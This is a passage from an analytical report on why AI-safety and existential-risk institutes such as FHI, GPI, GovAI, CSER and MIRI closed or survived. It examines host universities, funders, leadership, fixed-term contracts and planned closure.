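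GPI's closure weakens the argument that FHI would have survived if it had been more conventional. GPI published in the right journals and got permission to hire. Its conventional work may have spared it a freeze like FHI's, but it still lasted only about seven and a half years, while FHI lasted nineteen.

GPI's farewell page lists 14 placements for junior economists from its predoctoral programme, including Stanford, MIT, Oxford and two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics. There is no similar list for the postdocs and other researchers who were there at the end. The economist who was acting director in 2022 and 2023 moved to Open Philanthropy to lead its research on which causes deserve money. That move shows that experience at GPI could be useful to a funder, but not how the last members of staff fared.

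### How the governance team left Oxford

GovAI grew out of two earlier groups, one that started at Yale in 2016 and another that Allan Dafoe set up at FHI in 2017. The groups became GovAI in 2018, and GovAI left the University in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions.

GovAI gave a more specific explanation in 2021. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The University told the team that GovAI could remain an Oxford research centre only if he held both jobs, and that he could not do this. GovAI therefore decided to become an independent nonprofit.

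The two accounts are compatible, since the bureaucracy made independence attractive and Dafoe's new job forced a decision. GovAI said it had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly because it expected much less administrative work outside the University. Most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks by then, so it had less need for a base in Oxford. GovAI's account is probably more reliable about the immediate cause because it was written at the time of the move. But GovAI had a reason to be polite about Oxford, since several FHI researchers still needed the University's approval to join the new organisation.

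GovAI announced the move while it still had to form a board and raise money for the nonprofit. The Centre for Effective Altruism acted as its temporary fiscal sponsor, much as MIRI might have done for its own agent foundations researchers three years later.

When it relaunched, GovAI named a core team of ten, with another researcher about to join. It also had five advisers and 18 affiliates, including Carrick Flynn, who had worked on FHI's operations staff. Ben Garfinkel became acting director, and Dafoe became president and took an advisory role.

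The team kept some ties to FHI. Garfinkel was still a research fellow there and led FHI's own AI governance team while running GovAI, and GovAI stayed in Trajan House with FHI. Earlier accounts that the whole team left together are therefore a little too simple, at least for the first months.

The separation made an immediate difference to hiring. While FHI, in the same building and with the same main donor, was still under the freeze, the relaunched GovAI immediately advertised for a chief of staff and for research fellows from a range of disciplines, and invited applications for a three-month summer programme. It also planned a conference and research prizes, and considered making grants.

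GovAI still relied on a few donors after it became independent. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. About 80% of this money came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy could not close GovAI directly the way Oxford could close FHI, but GovAI would have struggled to replace so much money quickly.

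The move also created a conflict of interest. One reader of GovAI's announcement pointed out that GovAI planned to study how governments might regulate AI companies while an employee of one helped to lead it. A team member replied that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict, and that none of industry, policy or academia would have a majority on the board. Dafoe's later move to an advisory role reduced the problem but did not remove it. GovAI did not take money from private companies at the time, and the reader wanted it to make this a permanent rule.

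GovAI has now been independent for longer than it was part of FHI. It reports that its researchers have published in *Science*, the political science journal *International Organization* and the proceedings of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Sandberg calls it one of the leading institutions in its field. He is not a neutral judge of an FHI offshoot, but GovAI's publications support his view.

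### The Cambridge centre

CSER is FHI's closest counterpart at another university. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn founded it, and it started work in 2012. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, already knew from FHI how such an institute could get into trouble with its university.

The centre is one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which studies and teaches how technology changes society and the environment. Researchers from many disciplines should fit in more easily there than they did in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The arrangement may still have problems of its own, and a more suitable host does not guarantee enough money or administrators.

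CSER depends on outside money for some of its most important posts. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* lists a recommended grant of $1 million for the centre. The funder's support covered a full five-year post for a new director, Matthew Connelly, who was due to start in July 2023. According to the grant page, CSER could not have recruited a director without this help. The post would need new funding in mid-2028. The University of Cambridge also asks the public to support the centre on its page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

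CSER still had a varied staff in 2026. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists a deputy director, Jessica Bland, and researchers at several levels, including Charlotte Hammer, an assistant professor who works on health security. An assistant professorship is usually more secure than the short contracts that FHI offered. Connelly is missing from his alphabetical place in the list, so the list may be out of date or he may have left.

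CSER shows that a university can house an existential risk institute for more than a decade. But it is only about 14 years old, and FHI was 15 when the freeze began. In 2019, when FHI was 14, it had a crowded office, a large new grant and little outward sign of danger.

### The cases compared

The table compares these three institutes with FHI and MIRI. The third column lists each institute's largest or most important funder on record, which did not always provide most of its income.

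| Institute | Legal form | Main funder | Who could end it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Unit of Oxford University | Open Philanthropy, from 2017 | The Faculty, by not renewing contracts; the University, by closing it | Closed in April 2024 after 19 years |
| GPI | Unit of Oxford University | Open Philanthropy, with other donors | The University; funders could also have made it impossible to continue | Closed in July 2025 after seven and a half years, with no published reason |
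| GovAI | Part of FHI until 2021, then an independent nonprofit | Open Philanthropy, up to 2022 | Its own board since independence | Still open |
| CSER | Research centre of Cambridge University | Grants and donations, including $1 million from the Future of Life Institute | The University | Still open |
| MIRI | Independent nonprofit | A few large donors | Its own board | Still open, but ended its best-known research team and put policy first |

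Both closures happened in the same Oxford faculty, while both independent organisations survived. This is only weak evidence that independence is safer, because CSER has survived inside a university, and the members of MIRI's agent foundations team lost their jobs even though MIRI survived. GovAI also left Oxford with an experienced team and a willing donor, and a weaker group might have failed soon after leaving.

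FHI's long conflict with its faculty is the least typical part of its history. GPI, which has since closed, hired people in the same faculty during FHI's freeze, and nobody has documented a similar conflict between GPI and the faculty. MIRI's change from research to campaigning is also unusual among these five. GovAI, by contrast, kept its mission and core research when it left Oxford.

These five cases don't establish how often similar institutes close. Even if they were a random sample from a large number of such institutes, two closures out of five would be consistent with a true closure rate of about 5% to 85% (95% confidence interval). The sample also wasn't random, since this report includes FHI because it closed and the others because they resemble FHI or MIRI.

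The five cases are not independent, which makes them even less informative. The Faculty of Philosophy hosted both FHI and GPI, GovAI began inside FHI, and Open Philanthropy was an important funder of at least four of the five. One decision by the faculty or by Open Philanthropy could have affected several of them.

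## What made the two institutes fragile, and what might have protected them?

Neither institute ran out of money. FHI had large unspent grants, but it could use them to pay only people whom the Faculty agreed to employ.

MIRI could also have afforded to keep its Agent Foundations team. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) expected to have spent $5.6 million that year and to have $16 million left. It has not said how many people were on the team or what they cost, but a reader of *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* put a full researcher's pay at $10,000 a month. A team of five at that rate would have cost $600,000 a year, less than 4% of the $16 million. Taxes, benefits and administration would add to this, but not enough to make the team unaffordable.

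Savings can keep an organisation open, but somebody still decides whom it employs and what they work on. Five weaknesses might explain why those decisions went against the researchers:

| Possible weakness | FHI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| A host controls hiring and accounts | Yes, and this did the most damage | No |
| Dependence on one or two leaders | Yes, on Bostrom's attention | Yes, on Yudkowsky's and Soares's judgement |
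| Dependence on one large funder | Yes, but the funder stayed | Yes, but large donors kept giving |
| Informal structure kept too long | Yes | Slightly |
| Research justified by a single view of the future | Slightly | Yes, and this ended the Agent Foundations team |

### Control by a host

The Faculty controlled FHI's appointments, and most contracts were short. It could therefore shrink the institute by letting contracts expire, whereas most organisations would have to dismiss people.

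MIRI had no host. Its donors could refuse to give more, but they could not stop it from spending what it already had.

### Dependence on a few people

FHI needed more of Bostrom's attention than he wanted to give. Tanya Singh, who worked there for five years and was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on his office door only seven or eight times. Donors were paying in large part for Bostrom's thinking. But FHI had some matters with the University that only its director could settle, so when the University suspended him in 2023, FHI had nobody to negotiate for it.

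At MIRI the danger came from the leaders' judgement. The Agent Foundations team lost its place at the institute when its sponsors, Soares and Yudkowsky, lost hope in the work. Yudkowsky became chair of the board in 2023, which made his influence easier for outsiders to see but did not limit it.

An institute can depend less on its leader, but the leader then has less freedom to shape it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had much less freedom at CSER than Bostrom had at FHI. A board of senior professors was already in place when he arrived, and he has described his job as carrying out a shared vision in which he was one influence among many. CSER is still open, but it is quite different from the centre he would have built himself. FHI's unusual research probably needed a director who could ignore other academics' opinions, but that freedom also let Bostrom neglect the Faculty.

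### Dependence on one funder

Both institutes relied largely on Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. He co-founded Good Ventures, which paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, and in 2026 he gave MIRI $10 million himself. Without his gift, MIRI would have raised $6.3 million from its appeal and its other large donation, less than it expected to spend that year. MIRI had been preparing to devote much of 2026 to fundraising until the two large gifts arrived.

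This weakness did not cause either 2024 change. Open Philanthropy was still supporting FHI after the freeze began, and MIRI's reserves were above its own target when the team left. But the same weakness could have closed either institute in other circumstances. MIRI warned at the end of 2024 that if donors did not like the new strategy, it would have to "drastically change our plans" and scale back.

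### Informal structure

Sandberg writes that FHI gave very little weight to structure, process, plans and hierarchy. It held few planning meetings and used most of its meetings to discuss ideas. He thinks this sometimes backfired, and that a growing organisation needs more structure, although adding it without slowing everyone down is hard.

The difficulty of keeping track of colleagues' commitments grows faster than the staff. Four people form only six pairs, so they can all easily know what the others have promised the Faculty, but forty people form 780 pairs, too many for anyone to keep track of. At that size, a routine task such as cancelling a visitor's SIM card may not happen unless somebody is responsible for it.

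In a comment included in Sandberg's report, a former member of FHI doubts that its structure explained much of its success, and credits rare people and a particular intellectual culture instead. The commenter compares copying FHI's organisation to a cargo cult, which imitates outward forms without whatever made the original work. Sandberg largely agrees. He thinks anyone who wants to start another FHI should first ask which topics are important, then keep those topics at the centre of both research and administration. This is good advice for doing valuable research, but it doesn't help much with keeping an institute open. FHI had the right people and culture in 2019, and it lost most of those people because it could not renew or replace their contracts.

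MIRI's formal structure also lagged behind how it was run. Malo Bourgon had handled much of its daily business for years while Soares held the top job. There is no sign that this did serious harm, and by late 2023 MIRI had separate heads of operations, finance, research and communications. The Agent Foundations team had a less formal position, which depended on the support of two leaders. MIRI has not mentioned any agreement about how long that support would last or how the two leaders would review the team's work.

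### A single view of the future

Agent foundations research made sense at MIRI as long as the institute's leaders thought there was time to finish the theory before anyone built dangerous AI. Once they stopped believing this, the team's place at MIRI was no longer justified, however good its mathematics was.

MIRI changes course deliberately. In its January 2024 strategy, it wrote that when one of its characteristic beliefs or strategies turned out to be wrong, it should "just ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on". This is an admirable rule, because many charities continue programmes long after they have stopped believing in them. But it also means that no programme can last longer than the leaders' belief in it, and Soares and Yudkowsky held similar beliefs.

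A commenter on MIRI's strategy thought the institute relied too much on its own framework and was wrong to conclude from it that further research was doomed. The commenter wanted more people to approach alignment from unrelated starting points. Having that variety within an institute would also make it more stable. Suppose an institute has three programmes, each with a 20% chance of losing its justification in a given year. The chance that all three lose it in the same year is 20% if they rest on one forecast, but less than 1% if they rest on unrelated assumptions.

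FHI was better protected in this respect. It worked on biosecurity, AI, digital minds and the far future, and it could stop focusing on a subject while keeping the people who studied it. Around 2010 it concluded that the ethics of human enhancement would matter less over the coming years than AI and catastrophic risks. The institute changed its focus, but Sandberg and some others continued to work on the ethics of neuroscience. FHI could tolerate this partly because it had never promised a single plan for saving the world.

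### What independence secures

If FHI had been a separate charity in 2019, it could have signed its own contracts, set its own salaries and hired people without a conventional academic background. GovAI gained most of these freedoms when it left Oxford. Independence would therefore have been the most direct remedy for FHI's most damaging weakness.

Independence from Oxford would have had disadvantages for FHI too. Even if FHI would eventually have brought Oxford as much prestige as it gained, as Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested, it probably needed the University's name most in its early years, when few academics took existential risk seriously. An institute might reasonably start inside a university and leave once it has its own reputation, but FHI discussed leaving only when it was already in trouble.

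MIRI was independent throughout and still ended its best-known team. Because it had no host institution, the decision fell to its own leaders, who at least understood the research and could explain why they no longer believed in it. Independence protects an organisation from outsiders, but its leaders can still close a team. To be protected from that, the Agent Foundations team would have needed its own independence, with money that MIRI could not redirect. The fiscal sponsorship that MIRI considered and rejected would have come close to this.

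### A separate chief executive

MIRI has tried the division of labour that FHI only discussed. When Bourgon took over running the organisation in 2023, Soares said in MIRI's announcement that the change mostly confirmed existing practice. He praised Bourgon for work such as finding a rural home for staff who wanted to avoid cities during the pandemic, and getting it to run smoothly.

This arrangement suits an organisation whose leading thinkers would rather not manage it. It did not help the Agent Foundations team, because Soares and Yudkowsky had kept their influence over research. Both also sat on the board, unlike Bourgon.

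At FHI, a chief executive could have done more good. The institute needed someone with the time and standing to deal with the Faculty, especially while Bostrom was suspended. An anonymous critic of his leadership wrote in 2023 that the Faculty had frozen hiring until FHI resolved its administrative problems. Oxford has never confirmed this, but if it is true, a capable manager might have persuaded the Faculty to lift the freeze in 2021, when most of the staff were still there.

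Cotton-Barratt had described Bostrom as a bad delegator. A chief executive would have achieved little if Bostrom could overrule them on every form and procedure, so he would have had to give up control of administrative matters, including some he cared about.

### Relations with the host

Sandberg recommends that any institute inside a larger organisation invest in its relations with the people around it. Both sides need to benefit from the arrangement and recognise that the other benefits too. He also suggests finding "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders" to prevent misunderstandings.

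This protection takes by far the least effort. If each of Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings with the Faculty's head of administration took an hour, a year of them would have taken 12 hours, less than half the time needed to read and write 308 emails at five minutes each. An institute with unusual ideas can make itself easier to host by handling its paperwork in the usual way.

Sandberg also thinks operations staff need to understand what the institute is for, and he recalls that most of FHI's best administrators joined in its discussions and helped to write papers. Such staff can explain to a sceptical official why an odd request matters. But they are hard to replace, and FHI's experience suggests that an institute that relies on their devotion may wear them out.

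Good relations with an administrator can also disappear when that person leaves. FHI's staff said that relations became worse when a new chair arrived in 2018. A written agreement would last longer. It could state how many appointments the Faculty would process each year, how quickly, and how much the institute's donors would pay for the extra administrators. No such agreement appears in either Sandberg's or Ough's account. The Faculty might have refused to sign one, but FHI would then have learned before it expanded that its host could not support a larger institute.

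### Longer and less restricted grants

Sandberg thinks long-term funding with few restrictions on the topic is more valuable than a large sum. FHI's early years support this view. He quotes an old LessWrong comment in which someone at FHI blamed its scattered research on a shortage of unrestricted money and guaranteed future funding. FHI had to seek academic grants, which required it to do less important work. The commenter worried that private donors would see this work and decide not to give, leaving FHI even more dependent on these grants.

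After 2017 FHI had the kind of money that Sandberg recommends, but this did not save it. Ough even suggests that FHI and the Faculty grew further apart as the institute attracted funding with fewer obligations. This is plausible, because academic grants would have pushed FHI towards the journal articles that philosophers valued. Unrestricted money made the researchers freer to follow their own judgement and gave them less reason to satisfy the Faculty.

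Flexible funding made it easier for MIRI to end its research. When MIRI changed its strategy, it was relying largely on reserves from donations it had received in 2020 and 2021, when it was still mainly a research organisation. Almost none of this money seems to have been restricted to research, so the leaders could spend it on public communication instead. Restrictions would have protected the researchers better but might have forced MIRI to continue work that its leaders no longer thought useful.

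The best terms for a grant therefore depend on what the donor wants to protect. Unrestricted support helps an organisation survive a change of plan. A donor who wants a particular group to continue should fund that group for a fixed number of years, and should ask who would hold the money if the parent organisation no longer wanted to support the group. If the group is part of a university, the donor would also need to know that the university would let it hire people.

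### Separate budgets

MIRI's board gave its three leaders separate research budgets, so two of them could not easily block a project that the third believed in. This is a sensible way for a small organisation to keep pursuing different ideas.

But the budgets belonged to the sponsors, so the researchers needed at least one of the three to keep supporting them, or the organisation to pay for them from its general funds. A team would have been much safer with its own budget for, say, three years, and a review in the third. With a year's notice, Demski would have had more time to apply for grants while he still had a salary.

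This would have made MIRI somewhat less flexible. Its leaders believed the world might have only a few years left to prevent a catastrophe, so three years would have seemed a long time to commit to research they considered too slow. They could still have given the team a shorter commitment. Paying five researchers $10,000 a month each for six months would have cost $300,000.

At FHI, a team leader with a separate budget would have faced the same freeze as everyone else.

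### The dispute over fixed-term contracts

Sandberg recommends short contracts like FHI's, which other people think a successor should avoid. FHI offered to extend the contracts of perhaps 30% of the people it hired. Sandberg argues that short contracts let the institute take chances on unusual candidates, and he thinks they attracted people who truly loved the work and put off "careerists".

If FHI had been able to offer only permanent posts, it would have had to hire far more cautiously. A committee that expects to keep a researcher for 30 years looks for a conventional publication record, which many of FHI's best candidates lacked. But the 30% figure does not mean that the other 70% were failures, since the Research Scholars Programme, for example, was meant to last only two years.

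In the discussion of Sandberg's report, Richard Chappell accepted that short contracts can be useful for trying out junior researchers. But he objected that they exclude mid-career academics, especially those with families, who might contribute a great deal but would never give up a tenured post for a temporary one. He added that someone who refuses to gamble with an academic career is not necessarily a careerist.

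Another commenter, ClimateDoc, thought such contracts probably cause many mental health problems and discourage people who can't cope with having to look for a new job, or even a new career, every couple of years. ClimateDoc suggested that FHI had used the contracts to avoid the University's dismissal procedures. If so, the lesson might be to set up outside a university and offer "a sensible degree of job security".

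Neither side offered much evidence. FHI kept several senior researchers for well over a decade, so the contracts did not drive everyone away. But Sandberg would not have seen the people who never applied. The contracts also selected for personal circumstances, not just love of the work, because someone with savings and no children can accept a two-year post much more easily than an equally devoted researcher who supports a family.

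Short contracts also made the institute shrink faster once the hiring freeze began. If an institute starts with 40 people and loses 28% of its staff each year, roughly the rate Sandberg's estimate implies, about 15 remain after three years without hiring. If it loses only 5% a year, as a department with mostly permanent staff might, about 34 remain.

Sandberg's argument is strongest for a researcher's first contract. After two or three years, an institute should know whether a researcher fits, and it could offer the people it wants to keep a much longer contract or a permanent post. This would answer much of Chappell's objection if the institute also offered longer first contracts to established academics, whose work it could already judge.

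ClimateDoc's solution is less secure than it sounds. An independent charity can usually dismiss people more easily than Oxford can, so it has less need for short contracts, but its staff may also have less protection. Researchers on two-year contracts at least know when their jobs will end. MIRI announced the departure of the Agent Foundations team only about two weeks before it happened, although the researchers had known for some time that their future was in doubt.

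### Should an institute last forever?

Sandberg is not sure that survival is always good, which has been the assumption in this analysis so far. In a personal essay quoted in the discussion of his report, he passes on a friend's suggestion that every organisation should close after 20 years, and that people could recreate any that were still useful without the "accumulated dross".

Sandberg gives several reasons why organisations decline. People who want status or an income join a successful movement and gradually push out those who cared about its purpose. The original members may also turn into gatekeepers and administrators. In a shrinking activist group, moderates drift away, and those who remain become more extreme as they try to impress one another. Sandberg thinks FHI avoided all this and closed too early, but he finds some comfort in its not having outlived its usefulness.

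Other people from FHI also thought its main job was done. Bostrom wrote on his website that the kind of work FHI had been set up to do now had much broader support, and that the institute had "basically served out its purpose". Carrick Flynn, who blames Oxford for FHI's closure, wrote of its mission, "It is safe now". Dozens of organisations now work on subjects that very few people studied in 2005, which supports their view, though they may also have been looking for consolation.

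Under a 20-year rule, FHI would have closed in 2025, only about a year later than it did. MIRI would have reached its limit in July 2020, a few months before Soares announced that its main research programme had largely failed. Its leaders would then have had to decide whether to found a new organisation, and for what purpose. Without such a rule, they still spent the next two years considering what their purpose should be.

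A fixed limit would also do harm. An institute in its eighteenth year could offer a new researcher only two years of work, so it would have the drawbacks of short contracts even if its policy was to avoid them. When the limit came, its founders would have to find new money, staff and offices even if nothing was wrong. The theorists who left MIRI show how hard this can be, since two years later AFFINE's organisers were still trying to raise enough money to pay themselves the minimum wage. A serious review every five or ten years, with closure as a real option, would bring many of the same benefits with less harm.

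A planned closure would still have been much better than the one FHI had. If the staff had known the date several years in advance, they could have published the research in their private documents, helped junior colleagues find posts and moved unfinished projects elsewhere. They could also have agreed with donors on what to do with unspent grants.

Sandberg hopes for many separate organisations, each close-knit enough to develop substantial ideas and open to criticism from the others. He also borrows the idea of a metapopulation from ecology. A species that lives in several separate places can survive a disaster in one of them, because animals from the others can move back in. Research fields can work in a similar way. FHI's former staff, for example, took its subjects to Stockholm, to Forethought and to other parts of Oxford.

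An institute with a 10% chance of closing each year has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If there are five such institutes and their risks of closing are independent, the chance that at least one lasts ten years is 88%. But if all five depend on the same funder, one decision could close several at once, which would make the field much less secure.
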